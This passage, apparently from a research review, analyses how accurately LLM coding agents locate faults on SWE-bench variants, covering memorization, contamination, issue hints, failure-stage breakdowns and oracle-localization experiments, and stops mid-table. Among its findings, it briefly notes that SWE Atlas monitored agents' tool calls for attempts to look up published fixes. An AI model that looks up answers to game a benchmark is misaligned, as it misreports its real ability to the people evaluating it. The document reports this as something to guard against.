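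Adding a second, correct test may not solve the problem. Suppose the correct test and three passing tests run the faulty line, while only the bad test runs a particular line of setup code. There are two failing tests, so the faulty line scores 1 / √(2 × 4), or 0.35, and the setup line scores 1 / √(2 × 1), or 0.71. The irrelevant setup line ranks higher because no passing test runs it.

A test can also run the right code but assert the wrong behaviour. This especially harms mutation-based methods, which search for changes that make the test pass. A mutant that breaks the program in a way that makes such a test pass would get a high MUSE score. SemLoc's check has the same weakness, because it confirms any patch that passes the tests it is given.

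The harm also depends on whether the agent can look beyond the ranking. If the ranking is only a suggestion, the agent can still use the issue description to find the right code. But if the agent can read only the code that the reproduction test ran, a test that fails during setup makes the correct repair impossible.

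## Measured accuracy and what inflates it

Researchers report localization scores from under 20% to 97%, but much of that range comes from differences in tasks, models and scoring rules. A fair comparison runs several systems on the same tasks under the same scoring rule. Even then, the scores may overstate how well a system would search unfamiliar code, because the model may have seen the task in training or the issue may name the file that needs fixing.

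### Several systems on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in 2025, using their own benchmark, Loc-Bench. It has 560 Python tasks: 242 bug reports, 150 feature requests, 139 performance problems and 29 security problems. SWE-bench Lite is much less varied, with 254 bug reports among its 300 tasks and no performance problems. The bug reports in Loc-Bench date from after October 2024, so the models of the time were unlikely to have trained on them. A fix in Loc-Bench can change up to five Python files and ten functions, while every fix in Lite changes one file.

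The table shows strict Acc@k, which requires all gold locations to be among the first k predictions. Every system except CodeRankEmbed, an embedding model, ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores themselves are out of date.

| System | Loc-Bench, files (Acc@5) | Loc-Bench, functions (Acc@10) | Lite, files (Acc@5) | Lite, functions (Acc@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed | 74.3% | 43.4% | 84.7% | 58.8% |
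| Agentless | 67.5% | 42.7% | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| SWE-agent | 77.7% | 52.0% | 90.2% | 64.6% |
| OpenHands | 79.8% | 59.1% | 90.2% | 70.1% |
| LocAgent | 83.4% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 77.4% |

On Loc-Bench, every system scored 21 to 31 points lower for functions than for files, even though each could name ten functions but only five files. CodeRankEmbed had the largest gap. It also scored slightly higher than Agentless for both files and functions, partly because its lists were longer.

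All five systems did worse on Loc-Bench than on Lite, by 10 to 13 points for files and 11 to 18 for functions. Loc-Bench's newer issues may be one reason, but it also has more fixes that span several files and fewer bug reports, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of memorization.

LocAgent's lead over OpenHands at locating functions also shrank, from 7.3 points on Lite to 0.2 points (one task) on Loc-Bench. Someone who saw only the Lite results would probably overestimate the benefit of LocAgent's code graph.

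Chen and colleagues also found noticeably lower accuracy for feature requests, performance problems and security problems than for bug reports. They suggest this is because their training data contained more bug reports, which may have led to scaffolds better suited to bugs. The other types of issue may also be harder, since a feature request has no faulty code to find and a report of a slow program may not name the function responsible. The security results are the least certain because there are only 29 security tasks, so each one changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

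### Easier and harder benchmarks

More recent models show a similar drop on harder tasks. In *SWE-Adept* (He and Roy, 2026), one agent localizes the fault and another repairs it. The localization agent follows one chain of function calls at a time. It reads short previews of the code and loads the full code only for the candidates that look most relevant.

He and Roy tested it against earlier systems on Lite and on a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also used strict Acc@k, with three predictions for files and five for functions.

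| System | Model | Lite, files | Lite, functions | Pro, files | Pro, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRankEmbed | – | 76.6% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5.2 | 84.3% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 37.8% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 55.0% |
| OrcaLoca | GPT-5.2 | 87.2% | 64.2% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| OrcaLoca | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 57.5% |
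| SWE-Adept | GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 70.8% | 77.5% | 46.0% |
| SWE-Adept | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.0% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 63.3% |

With Claude, SWE-Adept found the gold file for nearly every Lite task but found all the gold functions for fewer than two-thirds of the Pro tasks. Seen alone, each result would give a very different impression of the system.

Accuracy is lower on Pro than on Lite partly because the scoring rule requires an agent to find every gold location, and Pro fixes often span several files or functions. An agent with an independent 80% chance of finding each gold function would succeed on 80% of tasks with one gold function but only 51% of tasks with three.

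Programming language explains less of the drop from Lite to Pro. On the Pro sample, SWE-Adept with Claude found the gold functions for 70.0% of the 60 Python tasks, 63.3% of the 60 JavaScript tasks, 58.3% of the 60 Go tasks and 57.5% of the 20 TypeScript tasks. The Python score is 17.8 points below the Lite score, which is most of the overall drop of 24.5 points. Each language's tasks also come from different projects, so the differences between languages may be differences between projects.

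The model made more difference than the scaffold. Switching from GPT-5.2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised function-level accuracy by 17 to 19 points in SWE-agent and SWE-Adept, while switching from SWE-agent to SWE-Adept raised it by 8 to 11 points. However, GPT-5.2 ran at a medium reasoning setting and used about a quarter as many tokens as Claude in SWE-agent on Lite, so it may have searched less. The open model Qwen3.5-27B did better than GPT-5.2 in SWE-Adept, scoring 75.4% on Lite and 51.0% on Pro.

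He and Roy also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same Claude model. Its function-level accuracy was 85.4% on Lite and 59.5% on Pro, two to four points below SWE-Adept's.

Accuracy is even lower for lines. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes results from SWE-Explore, a benchmark for repository search. General coding agents did well at finding and ranking files but covered only 14% to 19% of the lines that mattered.

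### Naming a file without seeing the code

The repositories in SWE-bench are public and popular, so a model may have read their code, issues and fixes during training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested whether this affects localization by giving models only the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asking for the path of the faulty file. A model can't do well on this test by searching the code.

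*The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports that the best model named the correct file for 76% of SWE-bench tasks, while the best accuracy on tasks from repositories outside SWE-bench was 53%. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) identify the model that scored 76% as OpenAI's o3.

The 23-point gap is consistent with memorization of the benchmark, but it could have other causes. The SWE-bench repositories may be better known, their file names may be easier to guess, or their issues may contain more clues. The 53% is also high for a model that can't see the repository. Evidently, a model can name many files from the issue text and general knowledge of how projects organize their code, without having seen the task.

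### Revealing an issue piece by piece

A stricter test is to check whether a model knows details of a task that it couldn't have learned from the prompt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried this on SWE-bench Verified. For each task:

1. Human experts split the issue into small pieces of information and ordered them from broad to specific.
2. The model received the task's ID and a few pieces, without the repository, the gold patch or the tests.
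3. The experts compared its answer with the hidden material and looked for correct details that the prompt had not contained.
4. They then revealed more of the issue, asked the model for something more concrete, or stopped.

The experts sorted the evidence into four grades: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the repair's logic, and recall of the patch or tests. They found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks for every model, and each model recalled the content of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

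The second figure is stronger evidence than the first. In django-15863, for example, a model that has read only that a template filter loses digits might use its knowledge of Django to work out that the filter is `floatformat`. An expert could count this as recall of a symbol, even if the model had never seen the task. The wording of a hidden test is much harder to guess. The task ID, which an agent doesn't normally need, may also help the model remember.

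An agent can succeed at localization just by remembering which file the developers changed, so memorization could inflate localization scores on more tasks than it inflates resolve rates.

### Renaming the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues then tested whether agents rely on familiar names. They replaced the names of a repository's directories, files, classes and functions with invented ones, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent saw the new names in both the issue and the code, but its commands ran on the original repository. In the full version of the test, they also reworded the issue, reordered functions within files and rewrote code near the fix without changing what it did.

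The table shows resolve rates on Verified in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

| Model | Original | Names changed | All changes | Increase in actions, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% | 81% |

The Gemini results cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its larger drop is not comparable with the others.

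Renaming hurt performance more than any other single change, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. The additional actions were mainly for localization. For GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, more than 80% of them were moving through directories, searching, reading code and running small checks.

In the task django-11999, for example, Django generates a `get_FOO_display()` method for some fields, and it overwrote a method of the same name that the user had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for the method's name in `django/db/models` and found the right file at once. In the renamed version, the method followed the pattern `render_%s_label` and the file was in a `storage_engine` directory. The agent listed files, looked through tests and settings, and built a small example before settling on the file. It submitted the same patch in both cases, but took 37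 actions in the original repository and 217 in the renamed one.

These results could reflect either memory or the ordinary use of names. `QuerySet` describes its class accurately while `LedgerSuite` is misleading, so the renamed repository might be harder to search even for a model that had never seen Django. To check this, the researchers repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.27% of them both with and without the changes, and the changes increased the number of actions it took by only 8%.

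This supports the view that familiarity causes much of the loss on Verified, but the check is small. The agent solved only 19 of the 110 tasks, so a loss proportional to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks.

### The case that memorization matters little

*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) accepts that models have probably seen the repositories, but cites three earlier papers that argue this contamination has only a limited effect. One of them, the original *SWE-bench* paper, found no correlation between a task's difficulty and the date the developers resolved it. If models had memorized older fixes, older tasks should have been easier. However, the models in that paper resolved at most about 2% of the tasks, so the comparison could hardly have detected an effect, and it can't show what later models have memorized.

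*BenchChecker* (2026) gives more recent figures, though only for resolve rates. It recalculated the scores of the top ten leaderboard entries after removing tasks it judged contaminated. The overall resolve rate fell by up to 11.8% on Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative drops, so an entry with a 70% resolve rate on Verified would still have a rate of at least about 62%.

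On Verified tasks that take a person one to four hours, the drop exceeded 20% for all ten entries, while on shorter tasks it was below 10%. *BenchChecker* concludes that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. However, the same absolute loss is a larger relative drop when the starting rate is lower, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated.

An agent's knowledge of a repository should arguably count toward its accuracy. A developer who has worked on Django for years goes straight to the right file, and nobody considers this cheating. If people will use an agent on popular libraries, its knowledge of those libraries is part of what makes it useful. This argument supports counting knowledge of where Django keeps its template filters, but not memory of the patch for a particular task, which wouldn't help with the next bug.

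### Hints in the issue

An issue can also make localization easy by naming the faulty file, quoting a stack trace or proposing a fix. To measure how much file names help, Tamoyan and colleagues removed SHERLOC's sources of information one at a time on Verified. The table shows recall@1 with Qwen3-235B.

| What the model received | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Tools, directory tree and original issue | 81.27% |
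| Tools, directory tree and issue with file paths hidden | 79.96% |
| Directory tree and original issue | 68.28% |
| Original issue only | 64.91% |
| Issue only, with file paths hidden | 57.86% |
| Issue only, with module names and line numbers also hidden | 57.86% |

Hiding the file paths lowered accuracy by 7 points when the model had only the issue, but by only 1.3 points when it could search the repository. File paths reveal some answers, but the agent would have found most of those files anyway. Similarly, when Tamoyan and colleagues hid file paths and repository names from ordinary repair agents, resolve rates stayed close to normal.

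The model still named the right file for well over half the tasks without tools, a directory tree or paths. Tamoyan and colleagues read 50 of these successes and found that the model had relied on well-known library functions and error messages that occur in only one module. They attribute this mainly to familiarity with the libraries and don't consider it direct evidence that the model had memorized individual tasks.

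The results for individual repositories fit this explanation. In one of the settings with hidden paths, recall was 85.3% on the 32 tasks from scikit-learn, a very popular machine-learning library, 64.0% on the 231 from Django, and 33.3% on the ten from pylint. But memorizing the tasks would probably produce the same pattern, because people discuss and copy popular projects more.

Tamoyan and colleagues estimate that exploring the repository contributes about 22 percentage points, the difference between 79.96% and 57.86%. This is a reasonable estimate of what the tools and directory tree add on these repositories. They would probably add more on an unfamiliar repository, where the model could guess less from the issue.

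With the tools available, the researchers in this experiment hid file paths but left function names, error messages and any proposed fix. These remaining hints can matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues grouped the Lite tasks by the distance in the code graph between the functions an issue mentions and the functions the developers changed. Every method did worse as this distance grew, but agents' results dropped less than those of the other methods.

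Real issues contain hints, so removing every hint would make a benchmark less realistic. But the issues in SWE-bench Verified may be clearer than usual, since OpenAI and the SWE-bench team made it partly to avoid the vague descriptions in the original benchmark. A score on Verified is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would handle reports from users who describe only what they saw on the screen.

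### Contaminated and faulty tasks

OpenAI has stopped reporting results on Verified. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for other kinds of coding work, attributes this to contamination. It also reports that Anthropic checked Verified, Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the suspect tasks from its headline scores. Pro is therefore not free of contamination, although its tasks are harder.

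Agents can also find a published fix while they work. SWE Atlas had to give its agents internet access, so its researchers checked the agents' tool calls for attempts to look up solutions. They recommend turning internet access off in future.

Memorization inflates localization scores, because a model that has memorized a fix has also memorized its location. A hidden test that rejects a correct patch lowers only the resolve rate, since localization scores don't depend on the tests. Evidence that many tests are faulty would therefore not by itself discredit a localization score.

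Other faults, such as vague issues and unrelated changes in the gold patch, tend to make localization scores too low. A benchmark can contain both memorized and faulty tasks, so its scores can be too high on some and too low on others.

### Which figures to use for which claim

The most reliable comparisons of tools come from studies that run them on the same tasks with the same model. Memorization may raise all the scores, but much of its effect should cancel out because the tools use the same model. The main remaining concern is that researchers compare their own system with others and usually know their own best. Chen and colleagues' LocAgent comes first in their table, and He and Roy's SWE-Adept comes first in theirs. A lead is more convincing if it also appears on a second benchmark, as SWE-Adept's does on Pro.

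Comparisons between models are less reliable on Lite and Verified, because one model may have memorized more tasks than another. The problem is worst when comparing an old model with a new one, because the new model's training data is more likely to include the tasks and discussions of them, so some of its apparent progress may be memorization.

Scores on Lite and Verified are a fair guide to file-level accuracy on a popular Python library, since the model's knowledge of the library would help in practice too. The Pro results are a better guide for less familiar code or larger changes. With SWE-Adept, the 2025 models found all the gold functions for 46% to 63% of Pro tasks.

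None of these studies measured accuracy on private code. Tamoyan and colleagues say that fully separating familiarity from search ability would require repositories that the model has demonstrably never seen. Until someone runs such a test, a company's best option is probably to test an agent on bugs its own developers recently fixed, giving it the original reports and the code from before each fix, and counting how often it finds the functions that changed.

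## The stage at which failed runs go wrong

On Lite and Verified, agents find the right file for most tasks, but they can still fail after finding it. Tracing each failed run to its first error shows that most failures by weaker models begin with the wrong file. Most failures by stronger models begin after the agent has reached the right code, though this depends partly on what counts as localization. Papers on localization often describe it as the main bottleneck in resolving issues. Agents spend about half of their turns searching, but the share of turns spent on a stage is weak evidence of how often it fails, and tracing first errors is a more direct test.

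### Assigning a failure to a stage

An agent that edits the wrong file will also edit the wrong lines, and its patch will fail the tests. To avoid counting one mistake several times, researchers often blame only the earliest stage that the agent got wrong. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, use four stages:

1. File localization fails if the agent never opened or edited the files that must change.
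2. Line localization fails if the agent found the files but never focused on the right function or lines.
3. Patch implementation fails if the agent reached the right code but wrote a fix that is wrong, incomplete or too narrow.
4. Verification fails if the fix is nearly right but the agent skipped the tests, misread their results or broke something else.

This rule prevents late symptoms from hiding an early mistake, but it can't show whether an agent that never found the file could have repaired it.

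A program can apply such a rule by comparing the agent's edits with the gold patch. This is quick and repeatable, but it treats every departure from the gold patch as a mistake. A person reading the trajectory can recognize a reasonable alternative fix, but reading thousands of runs takes too long. Large studies therefore tend to use a language model as the judge and have people check a sample.

Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge. For each failed run, they gave it the issue, a list of the files that the gold patch changes, the agent's patch and the last part of the trajectory. They didn't include the gold patch itself, so the judge had to infer which lines should have changed. It could also miss that the agent had opened one of the listed files early in a long run, because the prompt left out the earlier steps.

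Three people checked 15,610 of the judge's labels. Only 50 of these were for the stage at which a run failed, and the rest were for the purpose of a single step. On the failure stages, each person agreed with the judge 87.5% to 100% of the time. Each person checked different runs, so the results don't show how often people would agree with each other.

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort failures on their multi-language and Windows tasks into 11 categories. They report only that GPT-5.2's labels differed from human labels by no more than 20%, which could change the order of the largest categories. They also use different definitions, under which file localization fails if the agent didn't view every file that the gold patch edits, and line localization fails if it didn't edit the same locations as the gold patch.

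### How old breakdowns go out of date

Li and colleagues based their categories partly on a breakdown that SWE-agent's developers published in 2024. In it, 23.4% of the failures with GPT-4 were loops in which the agent made a faulty edit, got an error and never recovered. The GPT-4 run on django-15863, which had 28 syntax errors, went wrong in much the same way.

Such loops made up less than 4% of failures among the newer models that Li and colleagues tested. When one cause of failure nearly disappears, the other causes take up a larger share even if they haven't become more common. A rise in localization's share between 2024 and 2026 would therefore not show that agents had become worse at localizing faults.

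### Four models in one scaffold

Fan and colleagues compared four models in a scaffold of their own on the 500 Verified tasks. Three were Nemotron-3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. They kept the agent loop the same and varied three parts of the scaffold:

- With planning on, the model keeps a to-do list, which the scaffold shows it before every turn.
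- The model has either a set of tools for reading, searching and editing files as well as a shell, or only the shell.
- Context management shortens the history as it approaches the input limit, which was 128,000 tokens in these tests.

The default setting had planning, the full set of tools, and context management that first removed old tool results and then summarized the oldest turns. The other four context settings used only part of this context management or none of it, and the table gives the range of their results. The percentages are shares of failed runs.

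| Model and setting | Failed runs | File localization | Line localization | Patch | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B, default | 374 | 56.3% | 9.1% | 32.4% | 2.1% |
| Other context settings | 370–382 | 49.5–55.1% | 9.2–13.0% | 30.5–35.8% | 2.1–3.7% |
| No planning | 432 | 73.8% | 7.0% | 18.1% | 1.2% |
| Shell only | 449 | 76.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| Nemotron-3 120B, default | 280 | 44.3% | 8.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
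| Other context settings | 274–299 | 37.2–42.6% | 11.4–13.1% | 42.2–47.4% | 1.7–3.2% |
| No planning | 267 | 40.1% | 13.5% | 43.1% | 3.4% |
| Shell only | 288 | 42.9% | 11.1% | 40.1% | 5.9% |
| Nemotron-3 550B, default | 171 | 16.4% | 11.7% | 64.9% | 7.0% |
| Other context settings | 163–201 | 17.2–22.4% | 13.2–19.6% | 57.9–61.5% | 2.9–5.5% |
| No planning | 161 | 17.5% | 16.9% | 57.5% | 8.1% |
| Shell only | 153 | 20.5% | 14.6% | 57.0% | 7.9% |
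| Mistral-Medium-3.5, default | 157 | 16.0% | 16.7% | 60.3% | 7.1% |
| Other context settings | 157–167 | 14.7–22.8% | 10.3–18.6% | 52.7–63.0% | 5.8–12.3% |
| No planning | 155 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 56.2% | 5.9% |
| Shell only | 273 | 41.4% | 9.2% | 45.4% | 4.0% |

In the default setting, more than half of the 30B model's failures began at file localization. When the 550B model and Mistral failed, they had usually reached the right lines but then wrote a bad patch. The 120B model falls in between. It failed at file localization and at patching almost equally often, but if file and line localization are counted together, they make up 53.2% of its failures.

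Small differences in the table mean little. Across the five context settings, Mistral's file localization share ranged from 14.7% to 22.8%, although its resolve rate stayed between 66.6% and 68.6%. Fan and colleagues also ran each setting only once per task.

### Shares of failures and shares of tasks

The table seems to show that the 550B model is worse at writing patches than the 30B model, because patching accounts for 64.9% of its failures compared with 32.4%. But these are percentages of different totals. To compare the models, each figure has to be converted into a share of all tasks:

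share of all tasks = share of failures × (1 − resolve rate)

In the default setting, the 30B model resolved 25.2% of the tasks and failed 74.8%. The 550B model resolved 65.8% and failed 34.2%.

| Earliest failed stage | 30B, share of failures | 30B, share of all tasks | 550B, share of failures | 550B, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File localization | 56.3% | 42.1% | 16.4% | 5.6% |
| Line localization | 9.1% | 6.8% | 11.7% | 4.0% |
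| Patch | 32.4% | 24.2% | 64.9% | 22.2% |
| Verification | 2.1% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% |

The two models failed at patching on almost the same share of tasks. Patching makes up a larger part of the 550B model's failures mainly because that model has so few file localization failures.

Even the converted figures understate the larger model's advantage at patching, because it reached that stage much more often. Assuming every resolved run reached the right lines, the 30B model reached them on about 51% of the tasks and the 550B model on about 90%. Of those runs, 47% of the 30B model's and 25% of the 550B model's then failed at the patch. The larger model was therefore better at both finding and repairing the code, although the failure shares alone would suggest otherwise.

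### Runs that stop early

When Mistral lost its file and search tools and had only the shell, its resolve rate fell from 68.6% to 45.4%. The share of its failures that began at file localization rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. The number of these failures rose from about 25 to 113, an increase that accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 116 extra failures.

Many of these runs may not have searched in the wrong place, so the result is weaker evidence that search tools improve localization than it appears. With only the shell, 32.8% of Mistral's runs ended without editing any source file, compared with 1.2% in the default setting. The shell-only setting slightly helped the 550B model, whose resolve rate rose to 69.4%.

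Planning had a similar effect on the 30B model. Without planning, the median run lasted five turns instead of 40, and 58.4% of all runs ended while the agent was still looking for the code. An agent that quits on its fifth turn has not found the right file, so the earliest-stage rule counts the run as a localization failure. A reminder to continue apparently helps such an agent, but a better search tool might not.

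A small input limit can have the same effect. When Fan and colleagues reduced the limit to 32,000 tokens and turned off context management, an average of 78.7% of runs exceeded it. Most runs in this setting ended while the agent was still locating code. A breakdown by stage would count these as localization failures, although the agents had exceeded the input limit.

### Failed patches in the right file

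*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) used a program instead of a judge to compare three agents' patches with the gold patches. It recorded whether each patch edited all the gold files and all the gold functions. The table shows the results on Verified, with models from 2024 and 2025.

| Agent | Outcome | All gold files edited | All gold functions edited |
|---|---|---|---|
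| OpenHands | Resolved | 93.6% | 27.9% |
| OpenHands | Failed | 62.7% | 14.9% |
| SWE-agent | Resolved | 92.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent | Failed | 59.3% | 13.8% |
| Prometheus | Resolved | 95.8% | 31.9% |
| Prometheus | Failed | 67.1% | 16.1% |

Majgaonkar and colleagues conclude that failed runs often go wrong in detailed reasoning about the code rather than in searching the repository. As evidence, their abstract reports that 72–81% of failed runs identified the right files, but that range is for Lite, where every fix is in one file. On Verified, 33–41% of failed patches missed at least one gold file. Some of these patches may have edited another gold file, so the agent was not necessarily searching in the wrong place.

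These rates are about twice the file localization shares of the 550B model and Mistral in Fan and colleagues' default setting. The models behind these rates are older, which may explain part of the gap. The rule is also stricter, because it counts an agent that opened a gold file but didn't edit it as having missed the file.

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still pass the tests, so a mismatch doesn't establish that localization caused a failure. Fewer than a third of the successful patches on Verified edited all the gold functions. The program may have undercounted these patches by matching functions too strictly, since agents in other studies named all the gold functions for well over half of the tasks on Lite. Even at the file level, 26 of the 94 SWE-agent patches that missed a gold file passed the tests. Another 99 SWE-agent patches edited all the gold files but failed.

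### Twelve simple tasks that no agent solved

The 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection of 9,374 trajectories all failed on the same 55 of the 500 Verified tasks. Twelve of these tasks have a gold patch that changes at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each of the twelve would take a programmer less than an hour, and that four of them would take less than 15 minutes.

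Mehtiyev and Assunção read the trajectories of the best-performing agents on these 12 tasks. The best agent found the gold file in all 12 and edited it in ten. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor judgment about where in the program's design to make the change. For example, an agent might change a function that receives a bad value when the fix belongs in the function that produces it. In the other two tasks, one agent abandoned a correct fix, and another used the wrong commands for formatting mathematical text.

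One of the ten is matplotlib-23476, the saved-figure bug described earlier. Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for display on a high-density screen, and the `__getstate__` method in `figure.py` saves the doubled value instead of the original.

The best agent took 61 steps. It found `figure.py` and understood that the resolution was doubling, but it tried to prevent the doubling by editing four files in the code that draws figures on the screen. The gold patch leaves the doubling alone and adds three lines to `__getstate__` that restore the original value before the figure is saved.

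Each study's rules would classify this run differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção count it as correct localization followed by a fix at the wrong level of the program. Majgaonkar and colleagues' program would record a missed file because the agent didn't edit `figure.py`. Under Li and colleagues' definitions, it would be a line localization failure because the agent viewed the gold file but edited other locations. Fan and colleagues' judge could put it in either localization category or under patching, depending on how it interpreted "opened / edited" and whether the agent had paid enough attention to `__getstate__`.

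The 12 tasks show that agents can fail after finding the right file, but not how common this is. Mehtiyev and Assunção selected tasks with small fixes in one file, which are probably easier to locate than most, and looked at the best agents. The other 43 unsolved tasks have larger or more scattered fixes, where localization may fail more often. The 12 tasks also averaged 2.4 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.2 for 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved, so a patch had to satisfy more checks.

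### Other languages and Windows

Li and colleagues also describe localization as a major reason for failure on Linux and the major problem on Windows. They ran recent models on Linux tasks in six language groups and on a separate set of Windows tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest average resolve rate, at 35.8%.

The projects may be less familiar to the models than those in Verified, which would make searching harder. Li and colleagues' definitions also increase the number of localization failures. An agent that views three of four gold files fails at file localization, and a failed patch in the wrong function counts as a line localization failure even if the agent had read the right function.

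Li and colleagues also found that agents couldn't reproduce an issue or check a fix mainly because they had trouble running the project. The problem was worse on Windows, but failures to write a correct fix were much less common there. Many Windows fixes only required converting file paths or shell commands to the Windows format. When fixes are this easy, localization errors account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

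Other causes were less common on Linux. Agents broke a working feature in 5.9% of failed runs and reached the 100-step limit in 5.4%, so the limit was not the main reason that agents missed the right code.

### False beliefs about the code

An agent can find the right code and still misunderstand how it works. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied this by checking the factual claims that four open-weight models made in their reasoning on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A language model extracted 76,537 claims about the tasks from the 400 runs, and an agent checked each one against the task description, the repository and the documentation of its libraries. They estimate that at least 9.6% of the claims were false.

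Of the 400 runs, 188 produced incorrect patches. For each of these patches, an author worked out what changes would correct it and looked for false claims that could explain its defects. Such claims turned up for 127 of the patches, about two-thirds.

To test the connection, Wang and colleagues replayed each run to just before the agent submitted its patch, then told the agent the correct fact. The agent fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. This is good evidence that the false belief mattered, although a message so close to the answer might have helped anyway. Only 11.5% of these corrections resolved the task, because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the corrected behaviour. When they corrected all the relevant claims in a run at once, the agents resolved the task in 22 of the 188 failed runs.

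Few of the false claims were about location. Of the 773 that the researchers confirmed by hand, 11.3% named the wrong object, such as a file or function that didn't exist or wasn't the intended one. Another 53.3% named the right object but misdescribed its behaviour. In a task from Flipt, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a method to validate Redis cache settings and assumed the program would call it. But the program validated only the top-level sections of its configuration, so the new method never ran and the program accepted invalid settings.

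These percentages cover all the confirmed false claims in a sample of runs, including many that did no harm. Of the successful runs, 96.7% contained at least one false claim. The claims that caused defects may have a different mix of errors. Wang and colleagues also chose only tasks on which all four models finished normally and submitted a patch, which excludes runs that stop early. Those runs are a large part of the problem for weaker models such as Nemotron-3 30B.

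### Whether a wrong diagnosis is a localization failure

When an agent edits the wrong code, the cause is often a wrong diagnosis. To locate the fault in matplotlib-23476, the agent had to open `figure.py` and recognize that the saved value was wrong and the displayed value was right. Classical fault localization applies a similar standard, crediting a method for ranking the faulty statement highly rather than for finding the file that contains it. By this standard, an agent that opens the right file along with many others has completed only part of the search.

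But an agent can misunderstand code that it has located correctly. KGCompass chose the correct method in django-12589 but checked the wrong columns, so telling it which method to change would not have helped. If every misunderstanding counted as a localization failure, almost any incorrect patch would qualify, making localization the most common point of failure by definition.

A reasonable compromise is to count a wrong diagnosis as a localization failure only if it leads the agent to edit code where no correct fix is possible. The matplotlib run would then count, even though the agent opened the gold file, but the KGCompass run would not. Some cases would remain uncertain, because it is hard to prove that no correct fix was possible there.

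The line localization figures in Fan and colleagues' study come closest to this definition. In the default setting, line and file localization errors together still account for 65.4% of failures for the 30B model, which is the weakest, and about three in ten for the two strongest (28.1% for the 550B model and 32.7% for Mistral). However, the judge assigned these labels without seeing which lines the developers changed. A more direct test is to give an agent the correct location and see whether it can repair the fault.

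## How much a correct location helps repair

In a test called oracle localization, researchers give a repair system the correct location and count how many more tasks it resolves. This usually raises the resolve rate by about 6 to 14 percentage points. Many tasks remain unresolved, and in one experiment the correct location lowered the main measure of success.

### Why correlation is not enough

Runs that find the gold location succeed far more often than runs that miss it. Zhao and colleagues measured this on the 300 Lite tasks with Agentless, KGCompass and ExpeRepair, a workflow that reuses lessons from past repairs. All three ran on DeepSeek-V3. Agentless resolved 38.1% of the tasks on which it had found some of the gold lines and 1.2% of the others. For ExpeRepair, the figures were 34.8% and 0%.

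These gaps don't measure how much a better localizer would help. A clear issue with a small fix is easier both to locate and to repair, so correct location and successful repair would tend to occur together even if one didn't cause the other. The gaps also depend very little on how often a system misses the location. Agentless's figures imply that it found some of the gold lines on about 73% of the tasks, so a perfect localizer would have added new information mainly on the other 27%.

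An oracle experiment avoids the first problem by comparing results on the same issue, with the same model and repair stage, and changing only the supplied location.

### Gold lines in fixed workflows

Zhao and colleagues added the gold files and line ranges, without any of the replacement code, to each workflow's own candidate locations.

| System | Resolved unaided | Resolved with gold lines | Newly resolved | No longer resolved |
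|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 84 (28.0%) | 121 (40.3%) | 46 | 9 |
| KGCompass | 88 (29.3%) | 129 (43.0%) | 54 | 13 |
| ExpeRepair | 98 (32.7%) | 117 (39.0%) | 43 | 24 |

All three systems improved, but none resolved half of the tasks. With GPT-4.1 instead of DeepSeek-V3, Agentless went from 74 to 109 resolved tasks and KGCompass from 55 to 126.

Some of the gain came from runs that had previously ended without a patch. The three systems had 97 such runs in total without the gold lines and 9 with them. But on most of the newly resolved tasks (108 of 143), the system had previously submitted a patch that failed.

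In 42 of the 46 losses, the unaided system had already found some of the gold lines, so the oracle added little new information. Chance or the altered prompt probably caused most of the losses.

The size of the gain also depends on how a system presents the location to the model, and Agentless, KGCompass and ExpeRepair each include different context with it. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues ran all three through one shared repair stage. In the last column of the table, the systems also use the same method to turn the gold lines into a prompt, so their scores are identical.

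| System | Shared repair stage, own locations | Gold lines added | Gold lines with a shared prompt method |
|---|---|---|---|
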